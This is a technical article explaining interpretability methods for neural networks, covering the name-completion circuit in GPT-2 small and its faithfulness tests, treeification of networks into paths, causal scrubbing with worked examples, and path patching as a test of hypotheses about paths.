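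Later studies repeated the trace in other models. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) describes the same sequence of steps in a larger GPT-2 model, with the same kinds of heads at each stage. In *The Same But Different*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024) found similar circuits in GPT-2 small and in a model of the same architecture trained only on Chinese, though the Chinese model had no negative name movers. They also warn that the circuit researchers find depends heavily on how they construct the sentence pairs.

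### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

The final circuit contains 26 of the model's 144 heads. Besides those in the table, it includes eight backup name movers, which take over when the main ones fail, and three heads with less distinct roles (0.10, 5.8 and 5.9). Because each head matters only at certain tokens, the circuit includes just 1.1 percent of all pairs of head and token position.

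Wang and colleagues tested the circuit in three ways. The scores below are their 2022 results. Researchers were still re-analysing the circuit in 2026, in papers including *Every Ablation Is a Dose* and *Same behavior, different mechanism*. F(M) is the average logit difference of the full model M. F(C) is the same average when every head outside the circuit C is set to its mean value on p_ABC, calculated separately for each template.

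Faithfulness is the gap |F(M) − F(C)| between the average logit differences of the model and the circuit. The gap was 0.46, so the circuit achieved 87 percent of the model's 3.56. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues point out that errors can cancel when only averages are compared. If a circuit's logit difference were 2 too high on half the sentences and 2 too low on the rest, the gap would be zero.

A simpler circuit also passed this test. It had only 13 heads, leaving out the negative name movers, the backup name movers and three others. Its gap was only 0.1, so faithfulness alone was no reason to prefer the larger circuit.

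Completeness tests whether a circuit has left anything out. Suppose a model contains two identical circuits, either of which is enough, and a claim names only one. If one removes the named circuit from the model, the model still works, while the claimed circuit has nothing left. In general, for every set of heads K in the circuit, the score

|F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

should be small.

A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million such sets, so Wang and colleagues tried only some of them. For random sets and for whole groups of heads with the same role, the scores were small for the full circuit and much larger for the simpler one. They then searched for bad cases by building up K one head at a time, choosing at each step whichever of ten randomly drawn heads increased the score most. This produced scores of up to 3.09, or 87 percent of the original logit difference. One set it found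 consisted of heads 9.6, 9.9, 5.5, 5.8 and 2.2, which belong to three different groups. The two networks compared differ only in the heads outside the circuit, so those heads can matter a great deal once certain others are removed. The simpler circuit did about equally badly in this search, so the full circuit was more complete only when tested on random sets and whole groups.

Minimality tests for unnecessary heads. Removing a head may have little effect if another does the same job, so the test allows the researcher to remove other heads first. A head v passes if there is some set K for which removing v as well makes a clear difference:

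|F(C without K and v) − F(C without K)|.

For example, the circuit without head 2.2 had a logit difference of 2.28, and also removing head 4.11 reduced it to 1.31. Removing each head this way changed the logit difference by at least 1 percent of the original 3.56, though for some heads the change was barely that large. Without the name movers and negative name movers, removing backup head 11.9 only reduced the logit difference from 0.45 to 0.41.

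Wang and colleagues also used the circuit to make a prediction they could test without patching. If the model finds the answer by detecting repetition, repeating the correct name should cause more errors. They inserted a sentence that names Mary again, such as "Mary had a good day", before the part where John gives something away. The model rated the wrong name as more likely in 23.4 percent of cases, up from 0.7 percent. When the extra sentence mentioned John instead, the figure was 0.4 percent, so the added length was not the cause. This supports the role of repetition, although they conceded that someone could have found such examples without knowing the circuit.

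Wang and colleagues specified the circuit as a set of connections but computed all three scores by removing whole heads, as Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) note in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*. Every head left in place could still influence every later one by any route, including routes that the circuit diagram omits. For instance, the S-inhibition heads could still have acted on the name movers' keys and values, although the diagram shows them acting only on the queries. The 87 percent therefore measures how well the 26 heads perform with all the connections between them. Testing the diagram itself would also require cutting the omitted routes.

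## Giving every path its own input: treeification, December 2022

Treeification gives each path through a network its own copy of the input, so that individual paths can be cut. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, published the picture of a "treeified" network on 3 December 2022 in *Causal Scrubbing*, a series of posts proposing a test for whole explanations of a network. Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues had already called the operation Treeify(G) in an earlier draft of the posts, *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*. In 2023, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues gave it the compact notation used here.

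### The copying procedure

Call the nodes that read a node's output its consumers, and everything that feeds into a node, back to the input, its upstream part. The procedure is:

1. Find a node with more than one consumer.
2. Give each consumer its own copy of the node and of everything upstream of it.
3. Repeat until every node except the output has exactly one consumer.

The copies keep the original functions and weights, so nothing needs retraining. Paths can still merge on their way to the output but no longer branch.

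In the two-layer network from the background section, G(x) = f₁(A) + A, where A = f₀(x) + x. The input x feeds both f₀ and A, and A feeds both f₁ and the output, so x and A each have two consumers. Copying A first, with everything upstream, gives two copies of A, each with its own f₀ and x. Each x still feeds two nodes, so copying each x produces four inputs. Copying x first gives f₀ and A their own copies of x. A still has two consumers, and copying it with everything upstream duplicates both copies of x, which again makes four inputs.

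The order never matters, because copying separates routes without adding or removing any. Each copy of a node in the finished tree has a single route to the output, so a node ends up with as many copies as it had routes to the output in the original graph: one for f₁, two each for A and f₀, and four for x.

Written as an equation, the tree is the fully expanded formula for the network with a different label on each occurrence of x:

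G_T(x₀, x₁, x₂, x₃) = f₁(f₀(x₃) + x₂) + f₀(x₁) + x₀.

Here x₀ goes straight to the output, x₁ passes through f₀ alone, x₂ through f₁ alone, and x₃ through f₀ and then f₁. The numbering is arbitrary. If all four inputs equal x, both copies of f₀ return the same value, then both copies of A do, and so on to the output. The tree therefore gives the same output as the network, G_T(x, x, x, x) = G(x).

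### The example in numbers

Let f₀(x) = 2x and f₁(z) = z², with reference input x_r = 1 and counterfactual input x_c = 3. On the reference input, f₀ returns 2, A is 3, f₁ returns 9, and the output is 9 + 3 = 12. On the counterfactual input, the output is 81 + 9 = 90.

| Experiment | Copies set to 3 | Calculation | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference run | None | (2 + 1)² + 2 + 1 | 12 |
| Patch the path through f₀ and then f₁ | x₃ | (6 + 1)² + 2 + 1 | 52 |
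| Patch node f₀ | x₁, x₃ | (6 + 1)² + 6 + 1 | 56 |
| Patch node f₁ | x₂, x₃ | (6 + 3)² + 2 + 1 | 84 |
| Counterfactual run | All four | (6 + 3)² + 6 + 3 | 90 |

Changing only x₃ isolates f₀'s influence through f₁. This requires two copies of f₀, one that returns 6 to f₁ and one that returns 2 to the output. Patching the node f₀ in the original network sends 6 to both, so the result of 56 includes an extra 4 from the direct route.

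Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues give a realistic reason to single out x₃. Two layers may both matter for a behaviour even though the second does not use the first's output, for instance because the second is an attention layer that reads from a different subspace (a set of directions in the residual stream) than the one the first writes to. Patching either node would change the output and show that both layers matter. To check that the connection between them does not matter, the researcher has to change x₃ alone and find that the output stays the same.

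The row for f₁ illustrates that, in a tree, replacing a node's value with its value on another input has the same effect as changing every copy of the input upstream of that node. Here f₁ depends only on x₂ and x₃, which affect nothing else. Setting both to 3 therefore makes f₁ return 81, its ordinary counterfactual value, and leaves the rest of the network as it was. In the original graph, the x that feeds f₁ also feeds everything else, so changing it has side effects. Because trees have no such side effects, any combination of activation patches on a tree amounts to a choice of input for each path. Causal scrubbing and path patching differ in how these inputs are chosen.

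### Nodes, edges and whole paths

Patching single edges is more precise than patching whole nodes but less precise than patching whole paths. Miller and colleagues describe three equivalent ways to draw a transformer. The usual drawing has a single residual stream. A "factorized" drawing replaces the stream with a separate edge from each component to every later one, and the treeified drawing separates every path.

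In the two-layer example, the factorized drawing is enough. Putting the counterfactual value on its edge from f₀ to f₁ gives 52, the same as changing x₃. With a third layer f₂, that edge would lie on two paths, one going from f₁ directly to the output and one going through f₂, and patching it would change both. To change only the path through f₂, f₁ would have to send one value to f₂ and another to the output, so the researcher would need two copies of f₁. However, Barez and colleagues define path patching in their 2026 survey as replacing the value on a single edge, so the term no longer always implies control over complete paths.

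A tree can also mix more inputs than the original graph allows. *A comparison of causal scrubbing, causal abstractions, and related methods* (2023) has an example in which the input feeds B and C, B also feeds C, and both feed the output D. No set of patches on this graph can get three inputs to D at once. Even overwriting B and C with values from two other inputs cuts D off from the original input. The tree has separate paths to D through B alone, through C alone, and through B and then C. Each path can carry a different input because the tree has one copy of B that feeds D directly and another that feeds C.

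### Older expansions of the same kind

Veit, Wilber and Belongie had already expanded image classifiers into paths in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks* (2016), and called the result the "unraveled view". Each block in these networks adds its output to its input, as transformer layers do. A string of zeros and ones identifies each path, with a 1 for every block it enters and a 0 for every block it skips.

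Their experiments deleted blocks, which removes every path through them. Deleting one of 54 blocks halves the number of paths but usually made no noticeable difference to accuracy. With ten blocks deleted, one path in 1,024 remained, and the error rate was still around 20 percent. In an older kind of network, where every path passes through every layer, deleting any layer reduced accuracy to chance. The block deletions change large groups of paths together and give every surviving path the same input, so they cannot test a claim about a particular path.

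Elhage and colleagues used a related "path expansion trick" on a transformer with one attention layer and no MLPs. They wrote the model as a product of its layers and multiplied it out into a sum with one term per path, just as (1 + a)(1 + b) becomes 1 + a + b + ab. Each term describes one path's contribution to the logits, given the attention weights.

A nonlinear layer does not allow this separation. In the example, f₁ squares the sum of f₀(x₃) and x₂, which produces a term containing their product, so the paths cannot each have their own term. The tree keeps f₁ whole and separates only the inputs that reach it. This works for any network without loops, but the effect of changing one path can depend on the values along the others.

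### Choosing the graph

The procedure takes the graph as given, so the way a researcher draws the network determines which paths exist. Suppose f₀ and f₁ are each the sum of two smaller functions. Drawing these as separate nodes gives three ways past each layer, through either part or around both, and turns four paths into nine. Common rewrites of this kind include:

- **Heads.** Transformer code usually stacks the results of all the heads in a layer and multiplies the stack by a single output matrix. Elhage and colleagues cut the matrix into one block per head, which gives the same result as a sum of separate head outputs. Each head then has its own paths.
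- **Positions.** With a node for each token position, a researcher can claim that a head uses only the previous token, for example.
- **Subspaces.** An activation equals its projection onto a chosen subspace plus a remainder. With a node for each, a researcher can claim that later layers use only the projection.
- **Mean and deviation.** If the average of an activation has its own node, patching that node does nothing, because the average is the same for every input. The test then concerns the deviation alone.
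- **Estimate and error.** A researcher with a formula for what a component computes can write its output as the formula's prediction plus an error, and claim that the error does not matter. *Causal scrubbing: Appendix* (2022) recommends this for claims about continuous quantities. If the formula is poor, the error term carries information the network needs, and patching it damages the output.

Rewrites can also merge nodes. If several components jointly compute one feature, merging them into a single node ensures that they all receive the same input.

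Chan and colleagues accept any graph that computes the same function as the original, and they call this freedom to redraw the graph one of the biggest theoretical problems with their approach. The network in the example computes G(x) = (3x)² + 3x, which simplifies to 9x² + 3x. A graph drawn from the simplified formula has two paths, one through the squared term and one through the linear term. Changing the input to the first path alone gives 84, and changing the input to the second alone gives 18. No choice of paths in this graph gives 52, although it computes the same function as the original graph.

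The appendix mentions a more extreme rewrite that replaces the whole network with a table listing the output for each input. That graph has one path, and the claim that this path matters is true but doesn't explain how the network works. If the behaviour under study is the loss and the model is always right, the researcher could replace everything with the constant zero, and then no path would matter.

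A result about paths is thus informative only if the nodes correspond to steps that the network performs, and the test does not check this. The graph defined by the model's code is not necessarily a better choice, because programmers write that code for speed. Elhage and colleagues argue that the most efficient form of a computation is probably not the easiest to interpret. They note, for example, that programmers often prefer to stack the heads' results because this makes the multiplication more efficient. Researchers need to justify their choice of graph separately, such as with evidence that later heads actually read from a proposed subspace.

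### How many paths there are

A network of L residual blocks has 2^L paths, and the earlier figure of about 17 million for GPT-2 small treated each attention layer as one block. Separating the heads raises the number sharply. In each of the 12 layers a path can go through any of 12 heads or skip them all, which makes 13 options, and can then enter or skip the MLP. That is 26 options per layer and

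26¹² ≈ 9.5 × 10¹⁶

paths in total. A computer that evaluated a billion of them per second would need about three years.

A finer graph has more paths. If a path can enter a head through its query, key or value, each layer offers (3 × 12 + 1) × 2 = 74 options and the total rises to about 2.7 × 10²². Neither total includes the movement of information between token positions, which makes the number of paths grow with the length of the prompt.

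Most of these paths may contribute very little. In the networks that Veit and colleagues studied, a typical path goes through about half the blocks, and with 54 blocks more than 95 percent of paths go through between 19 and 35. But the training signal that reaches the first layer along a path shrinks roughly exponentially with the number of blocks the path goes through. In a 110-layer network, most of the signal came along paths only 10 to 34 layers deep. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues cite this work for the view that a small set of fairly short paths often accounts for most of a network's behaviour. Veit and colleagues measured training signals in image classifiers, so their result is only indirect evidence about language models. However, the name-completion circuit in GPT-2 small fits the pattern, since its chain from the previous-token heads to the name movers passes through just four heads.

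### Computing the result without building the tree

Redwood Research uses recursion to avoid storing 10¹⁶ copies of an input. To compute the output, a procedure calls itself on each node that feeds the output, then on the nodes that feed those, until it reaches the input. Each call corresponds to one node of the tree, but the program never holds the whole tree in memory. Where everything upstream of a node carries the same input, the recursion can stop and use the node's value from an ordinary run.

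The number of different inputs therefore depends on the claim being tested, not on the number of paths. Redwood Research studied a small model that checks whether parentheses balance, and its most detailed test of that model combined up to 51 inputs: four for each of two heads, one for each of 42 sequence positions for a third head, and one for everything else.

Caching, which means saving a result for reuse, reduces the work further. Suppose a researcher claims that only the path through f₁ alone matters. Every copy except x₂ then receives the counterfactual input, and the calculation is

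f₁(f₀(x_c) + x_r) + f₀(x_c) + x_c = (6 + 1)² + 6 + 3 = 58.

The tree contains two copies of f₀, but both receive x_c, so the program computes f₀(x_c) once. It needs to evaluate two copies of a node separately only if they receive different inputs.

With caching, patching a single path takes no more computation than about two ordinary runs. The first run, on the reference input, gives the normal value of every block. We then evaluate each block on the path once more, replacing the old value from the previous step with the new one in the stream. For x₃ in the example, f₀ returns 6 instead of 2. The input to f₁ changes from 3 to 3 − 2 + 6 = 7, so f₁ returns 49 instead of 9, and the output is 12 − 9 + 49 = 52. In a network of L blocks, this takes at most 2L evaluations, even though the tree has 2^L paths.

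The amount of computation becomes a serious problem when many paths carry different inputs. If the two copies of f₀ received different counterfactual inputs, the program would have to evaluate both, and in a deep network the number of distinct copies can grow as fast as the number of paths. Miller and colleagues describe treeified tests as often intractable for this reason and left them out of their experiments.

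Searching for important paths is harder than testing a given one, since even a quick test takes too much compute to repeat 10¹⁶ times. In *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution*, Liu, Ganguli and colleagues (2026) avoid trying every path by scoring them with derivatives instead of patches. A path's score is the product of each neuron's sensitivity to the previous neuron on the path, accumulated as the input moves gradually from a baseline to its actual value. The scores of all paths add up exactly to the change in the output.

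To find the highest scores, their algorithm builds paths one neuron at a time. For each partial path, it calculates an upper limit on the score that any completion could reach, and it always extends the partial path with the highest limit. Once a complete path scores higher than every remaining limit, no unexplored path can beat it. Liu and colleagues ran the search on a laptop for a network with 784 inputs and 12 layers of 128 neurons, which has about 10²⁸ paths. The running time grew roughly in proportion to the number of top paths requested, though this isn't guaranteed for every network. The scores match path patching results in linear networks but can differ from them in nonlinear ones, so the search can suggest which paths to test, but they still need to be patched.

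## Causal scrubbing: testing a whole explanation on the tree, December 2022

Once every path has its own copy of the input, the researcher must choose what to put in each copy. Causal scrubbing bases this choice on an explanation of the network. Any explanation implies that certain inputs are interchangeable at certain points in the computation. The method randomly makes as many of these swaps as possible at once and checks whether the network performs as well as before.

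Redwood Research treats a hypothesis about a network as a claim about which activations one can resample without affecting the network's behaviour. Causal scrubbing can therefore test claims about what information a component carries, as well as which routes matter. In their November 2026 survey, Barez and colleagues still name causal scrubbing as one of two popular ways to check whether a circuit causes a behaviour.

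### Two graphs and a map

Chan and colleagues write a hypothesis as a triple (G, I, c):

- G is a computational graph of the network, together with the measure that defines the behaviour. To explain a low loss, the researcher includes the correct label in each input and makes the loss the final node.
- I, the interpretation, is usually a smaller graph in which each node computes a simple feature of the input.
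- c assigns each node of I to a different node of G. It pairs input with input and output with output, and every edge in I must have a counterpart in G.

In the running example, each input consists of three numbers, z₁, z₂ and z₃, and a label that is true or false. Components A, B and C read the numbers, D reads A, B and C, and the last node computes the loss from D and the label. The hypothesis is that A represents whether z₁ is greater than 3, B represents whether z₂ is greater than 3, and D represents whether at least one of these is true. The corresponding nodes of the interpretation are called A′, B′ and D′.

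C has no counterpart in I, which amounts to claiming that C is unimportant. An edge between two important nodes can also be unimportant. The interpretation connects z₂ to B′ but not to A′, so we should be able to change the z₂ that A receives while preserving the z₂ that B receives, which requires the tree's separate copies of z₂.

The map c pairs up nodes but does not specify how A's activation encodes "true" or "false". The test uses only how the interpretation groups inputs, with inputs where z₁ is greater than 3 in one group and all others in the other. The claim that A represents whether z₁ is at most 3 would produce the same groups and therefore the same score.

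### The algorithm on the small example

Suppose the reference input is (5, 6, 7) with the label "true". The algorithm starts at the loss and works back towards the input. For each important parent of a node, it draws a random input on which the interpretation gives that parent the same value as on the reference input. It then repeats this at the parent, with the new input as the reference. All the unimportant parents of a node take their values from a single random input.

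One run might go as follows:

| Value needed | Condition | Input drawn |
|---|---|---|
| D | D′ is true, as for (5, 6, 7) | (8, 0, 4) |
| A | A′ is true, as for (8, 0, 4) | (6, 2, 9) |
| B | B′ is false, as for (8, 0, 4) | (1, 3, 5) |
| C | None | (2, 9, 1) |
| z₂ and z₃ for A | None | (0, 8, 2) |
| z₁ and z₃ for B | None | (9, 4, 8) |

A runs on (6, 8, 2), with z₁ = 6 from its own input and the other two numbers from the random input. B likewise runs on (9, 3, 8), and C runs on (2, 9, 1). Only the label remains from the reference input. B′ has changed from true to false, which the hypothesis allows because D′ is true either way.

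If the hypothesis is right, D still outputs "true" and the loss stays low. If A instead detected numbers above 4, an input with z₁ = 4 would sometimes replace one with a larger z₁, and the loss would rise.

In pseudocode, the procedure is:

```
scrub(node, ref):
    if node is the input: return ref
    other = a random input
    for each parent of node in G:
        if I has the matching connection:
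            new = a random input that gives the parent's
                  counterpart in I the same value as ref does
            parent's value = scrub(parent, new)
        else:
            parent's value = its ordinary value on other
    return node's output, computed from its parents' values
```

The researcher averages scrub(loss, x) over many random inputs x and compares the result with the network's ordinary average loss. Chan and colleagues prefer comparing averages to comparing individual outputs because some of what a network does is noise. Matching every output would mean explaining that noise too, even for an untrained network with random weights. But errors in opposite directions can cancel in an average, as they can in the faithfulness score for the name-completion circuit.

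Unimportant parents of the same node share an input so that the result depends less on how the researcher draws the graph. Otherwise, an attention layer drawn as one node would receive one random input, while the same layer drawn as twelve heads would receive twelve. Unimportant parents of different nodes get different inputs by default, but a researcher can specify that they share one.

Caching saves little computation because the algorithm keeps drawing new inputs. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) describes causal scrubbing as impractical for even somewhat complicated hypotheses.

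The dataset also limits what the method can test, since a swap requires another input with exactly the same value. Redwood Research gives the example of a property that depends on a particular first name appearing at token positions 12, 45 and 317 and a particular surname at three others. Probably only one text in a web dataset has this property, so the algorithm could only swap it with itself. Continuous features cause a similar problem, because two inputs may have nearly equal values but not identical ones.

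### What "unimportant" means

Redwood Research prefers resampling ablation to replacing a component's output with zeros or a mean because it takes "unimportant" to usually mean that the component carries no information about the current input that matters for the task. Resampling tests this claim directly, because it removes only the component's connection to the current input. Researchers rarely mean the stronger claim that the network never uses the component's output at all. One could test that claim by inserting enormous numbers, but this would break almost any network.

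Chan and colleagues illustrate the difference between zeroing and resampling with a model that normally computes its answer from modules M1 and M2. During training, dropout (a technique that randomly switches off parts of a network) sometimes set M2 to zero, and the model learned to use M3 instead when it did. Zeroing M2 therefore does little harm, which makes M2 look unimportant. Resampling M2 gives the model plausible but wrong information, so its performance falls.

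Most tests of a circuit replace only what lies outside it. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) notes that in causal scrubbing, the researcher intervenes on every connection, including those inside the claimed circuit. A connection outside the circuit carries a completely random input, and one inside it carries a random input that has the same value for the relevant feature. This makes the test stricter than the faithfulness score for the name-completion circuit, which left the circuit's own heads running on the reference sentence.

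### What the random inputs preserve

Chan and colleagues prove two results about the tree's inputs. They first add nodes to I for the unimportant parts of the network and give each of these nodes the same value on every input, so the inputs to those parts can be swapped freely. I and the network's graph then have the same shape, so their treeified versions have the same number of input copies. An ordinary run puts one random input from the dataset in every copy, while a scrubbed run usually puts different inputs in them.

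Lemma 1 states that the values entering any node of the interpretation have the same joint distribution in scrubbed runs as in ordinary ones. For example, if A′ and B′ are both true for 30 percent of the dataset, they will both be true in 30 percent of scrubbed runs on average, even though A and B receive separately drawn inputs.

The proof follows the input that the algorithm assigns to each node. The output node gets a random draw from the dataset. At each important parent, the algorithm replaces this input with a random member of the same group, meaning the inputs that give the parent the same value. This leaves each input's overall probability unchanged. If a group contains 4 of 10 equally likely inputs, the original draw falls in the group with probability 0.4, so the new draw picks each member with probability 0.4 × ¼ = 0.1, as before. Repeating this argument shows that the input assigned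 to every node follows the distribution of the dataset. The inputs assigned to a node's parents agree with the node's own input on the values that enter it, so those values are the ones an ordinary run on a random input would produce.

Many ways of choosing the inputs satisfy Lemma 1, including the ordinary one, which uses the same input everywhere. By Theorem 2, causal scrubbing is the one whose distribution has the highest entropy. Entropy, written H, measures how unpredictable a random draw is. For N equally likely outcomes, it equals log₂ N bits.

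A small example illustrates the theorem. The dataset has only six inputs, (1, 1), (2, 2) and so on up to (6, 6), and the network has A and B feeding D. The hypothesis is again that A represents whether the first number is greater than 3 and B represents whether the second is. The tree has one copy of the input for A and one for B.

| How the two inputs are chosen | Possible pairs | Entropy | Satisfies Lemma 1? |
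|---|---|---|---|
| Same input for both | 6 | 2.58 bits | Yes |
| Causal scrubbing | 18 | 4.17 bits | Yes |
| Two unrelated inputs | 36 | 5.17 bits | No |

In this dataset, A′ and B′ are always equal. Causal scrubbing preserves this equality and randomises everything else, so A may run on (4, 4) while B runs on (6, 6). If A and B ran on unrelated inputs, A′ would often be true and B′ false, a combination that D′ never receives in ordinary runs.

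The proof of the theorem moves from the output towards the inputs, one node at a time. Let a be the values entering a node, b the node's output, and r the values on the other branches of the tree at that stage. Since a determines b,

H(a, r) = H(a) + H(b, r) − H(b) − MI(a; r | b),

where the last term is the mutual information between a and r given b, or how much they reveal about each other beyond what b already reveals. Lemma 1 fixes H(a) and H(b), and the previous step has already made H(b, r) as large as possible. The total is therefore greatest when the last term is zero. Causal scrubbing achieves this because it chooses what feeds the node using only the value b. If the number of possible inputs is finite, no other distribution reaches the same maximum.

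### The independence claim

The theorem shows that a hypothesis commits a researcher to claiming, for every node of the interpretation, that the node's value is the only relevant link between what lies upstream of it and the rest of the computation. If A′ is true, it should not matter which input made it true, or whether that input has anything else in common with the inputs that feed B and C.

A network can violate this claim even if A and B carry exactly the information that the hypothesis assigns to them. Suppose that A and B each compute 1 for true or 0 for false, but A adds z₃ to its output and B subtracts z₃ from its own. D adds the two outputs and answers "true" if the sum is greater than ½. On the reference input (5, 6, 7), A outputs 8 and B outputs −6. The z₃ terms cancel, so the sum is 2 and D answers correctly. In the scrubbed run above, A receives (6, 8, 2) and outputs 3, while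 B receives (9, 3, 8) and outputs −8. The sum is −5, and D wrongly answers "false".

The hypothesis fails the test because it leaves out the requirement that A and B receive the same z₃. The researcher could repair it by merging A and B into one node, which would receive a single value of z₃. That value could still come from a random input, because any value would cancel out. A hypothesis can therefore score poorly because it misses a relationship between components, even if it describes each one accurately.

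The Alignment Research Center's (ARC) work on "heuristic explanations" strongly influenced Redwood Research's treatment of unmentioned relationships. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) treats quantities as unrelated until someone gives a reason to do otherwise, for instance by estimating the average of a product as the product of the averages. Unlike a valid proof, such an estimate can be overturned by someone who points out a correlation. Redwood Research regards explanations of networks as provisional in the same sense, partly because ignoring a correlation can make a scrubbed network perform better than it should.

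### A network that checks parentheses

Redwood Research tried the method on a transformer with three layers and two heads per layer, which had learned to classify strings of up to 40 parentheses as balanced or unbalanced. Unlike GPT-2, this model lets each position attend to later positions as well as earlier ones. It correctly classified 99.99 percent of the randomly generated strings used for the test, with an average loss of 0.0003.

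A string is balanced if it contains equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses and if the opening ones never outnumber the closing ones when the string is read from right to left. Earlier analysis had suggested that the model checks both conditions by calculating, for each position, the proportion of parentheses from there to the end of the string that are opening ones. This proportion must be exactly half at the first position and no more than half anywhere else.

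The researchers divided their explanation into three claims:

1. Three heads pass the important information directly to the output. Heads 1.0 and 2.0 represent whether the string has equal counts and starts with an opening parenthesis. Head 2.1 represents whether it passes the right-to-left check.
2. Heads 1.0 and 2.0 depend only on the position of the first parenthesis. There, head 0.0 supplies the overall share of opening parentheses, and the embedding shows whether the string starts with one.
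3. Head 2.1 depends on every position, and what matters at each is whether the right-to-left check fails there.

Suppose the reference string in a test of claim 1 is `()`, which is balanced. Head 1.0 might take its output from `())(`, which has equal counts and starts with an opening parenthesis but fails the right-to-left check. Head 2.0 would take its output from another string that meets the same two conditions. Head 2.1 might take its output from `))`, which passes the right-to-left check but has unequal counts. Everything else that feeds the output comes from an unrelated string. Neither of the strings shown is balanced, but the three heads together should still indicate that `()` is, because each head's output comes from a string that passes the check claim 1 assigns to that head.

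### Percentage of loss recovered

To put the results on a common scale, Chan and colleagues define the percentage of loss recovered as

(L_scrubbed − L_random) / (L_model − L_random) × 100,

where L_scrubbed is the average loss in the scrubbed runs and L_model is the ordinary loss. L_random is the loss after shuffling the model's outputs among the strings, so that they no longer correspond to the labels. The model scores 100 percent with no internal swaps, and the hypothesis that nothing in it matters scores 0. A score can also be negative or above 100.

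For the parenthesis model, L_random is 4.30. The results, each based on 2,000 scrubbed runs, were:

| Claims tested | Average loss | Loss recovered | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 93% | 91% |
| 1 and 2 | 0.53 | 88% | 87% |
| 1 and 3 | 0.68 | 84% | 88% |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 1.22 | 72% | 82% |

Chan and colleagues chose shuffled outputs as the baseline because they wanted to explain why the model makes the guesses it does. But this baseline makes the percentage of loss recovered look high. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues warn that if a network is usually right and very confident, shuffling produces an enormous loss, so even a poor hypothesis appears to recover nearly all of it. They suggest instead using the loss from guesses that are uniform or match the frequency of each class.

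The warning applies here. About 26 percent of the strings are balanced, so shuffling gives the wrong answer about 39 percent of the time. An average loss of 4.30 therefore implies a loss of about 11 on each wrong answer, which means giving the right answer a probability of roughly 1 in 60,000. A model that ignored the string and always gave "balanced" a probability of 26 percent would have a loss of only 0.57. If that loss were the baseline, claim 1 would recover about 48 percent instead of 93, and the three claims together would score about −113 percent.

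The full explanation still has some value. The scrubbed model is right 82 percent of the time, while always answering "unbalanced" would be right 74 percent of the time, so the model retains some information about the string. Its loss is so high because it is often very confident when it is wrong. The percentages are more useful for comparing hypotheses about the same model than for judging whether any one of them is good enough.

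### Why more specific claims score lower

Claim 1 does not specify how the three heads get their information. Each head takes its output from a complete run on one string, so everything inside that run is consistent. Claims 2 and 3 allow further swaps within those runs, which lower performance only if the claims are slightly wrong. Most of the 51 inputs combined in the most detailed test come from these further swaps.

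Even claim 1 is not quite right. Chan and colleagues measured how much evidence each head contributes and found that head 2.0 counts against balance for about half of the strings that fail only the right-to-left check. Using such a string as a replacement when the reference is balanced can make the model answer "unbalanced", although claim 1 implies that the replacement should be harmless. An earlier version of claim 1, which said that heads 1.0 and 2.0 represented only equal counts, had an average loss of 1.31 on balanced strings and 0.25 on unbalanced ones. It recovered 88 percent overall, and adding the condition about the first parenthesis raised this to 93 percent.

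Claim 3 is especially sensitive to small errors because a failure at one position is enough to make head 2.1 signal that the string is unbalanced. If 5 percent of the values that pass the check at a given position still make the head respond as if the check had failed, those misleading values may be concentrated in a few strings in ordinary runs. But when the values at 40 positions are drawn independently, the chance that at least one is misleading is 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or about 87 percent. A claim that is 95 percent accurate at each position could therefore fail on most balanced strings.

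The researchers reduced this problem by describing the check more accurately. Head 0.0 attends mostly to the current and later positions but also gives some weight to earlier ones. When they adjusted the proportions to reflect this, the loss recovered by claims 1 and 3 rose from 77 percent to the 84 percent in the table.

The errors also compound. Compared with claim 1 alone, adding claim 2 raises the loss by 0.23 and adding claim 3 raises it by 0.38, but adding both raises it by 0.92, well above the sum of 0.61. This may be because the final answer depends on all three heads, so a small error in one may matter only if another has already weakened the evidence for the right answer.

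A modest drop is also weak evidence that the added detail is correct. For an early version of claim 2, the researchers gave heads 1.0 and 2.0 a completely random output from head 0.0 instead of one that agreed on the relevant check. The loss recovered fell only from 88 to 84 percent, so a hypothesis that got the role of head 0.0 entirely wrong would have scored almost as well.

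## Path patching as a test of any set of paths, 2023

Causal scrubbing requires a researcher to say what the important components represent, but often a researcher only suspects that certain paths matter. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues turned path patching into a test for this weaker kind of claim. Their version can test any set of complete paths from input to output, whereas the 2022 procedure for the name-completion circuit examined one sender and its receivers at a time. *APP* (2025), a method for speeding up the search for circuits, still uses the older form, which defines a path by a sender and a receiver.

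### The hypothesis and its score

A hypothesis H has four parts, (G, δ, P, D):

- G is the computational graph.
- δ measures how much two outputs differ, for example by the absolute difference between two numbers or the KL divergence between two probability distributions.
- P is the set of important paths.
- D is a distribution over pairs of inputs (x_r, x_c).

The reference input x_r usually comes from ordinary data. The counterfactual input x_c can be another random example, an edited version of x_r, an average input or zeros.

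To run the test, the researcher gives each path its own copy of the input, as in the tree construction. Important paths receive x_r, and all other paths receive the same x_c. If p_i is the path that starts at the i-th copy of the input, the patched output is

G_H(x_r, x_c) = G_T(x_1, …, x_N), with x_i = x_r if p_i is in P and x_i = x_c if not.

If the hypothesis were exactly right, this would equal G(x_r) for every pair. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues found that standard too strict for modern networks, because meeting it means restricting the dataset severely or calling nearly everything important. They therefore measure the average unexplained effect,

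AUE(H) = E[δ(G(x_r), G_H(x_r, x_c))],

where E is the average over pairs drawn from D. For comparison, the average total effect is what happens when every path receives the counterfactual input:

ATE(H) = E[δ(G(x_r), G(x_c))].

The two combine into a percentage:

proportion explained = (1 − AUE(H) / ATE(H)) × 100%.

In the two-layer example with x_r = 1 and x_c = 3, the output is 12 on the reference input and 90 on the counterfactual input, a total effect of 78. The claim that every path matters except the one through f₀ and then f₁ gives a patched output of 52. This leaves 40 of the 78 unexplained, so the claim explains 49 percent. The claim that only the path through f₁ alone matters gives an output of 58 and explains 41 percent. The first claim explains slightly more but names three paths instead of one. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues prefer the lower AUE when two hypotheses have the same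 number of paths, but they give no rule for weighing accuracy against the number of paths.

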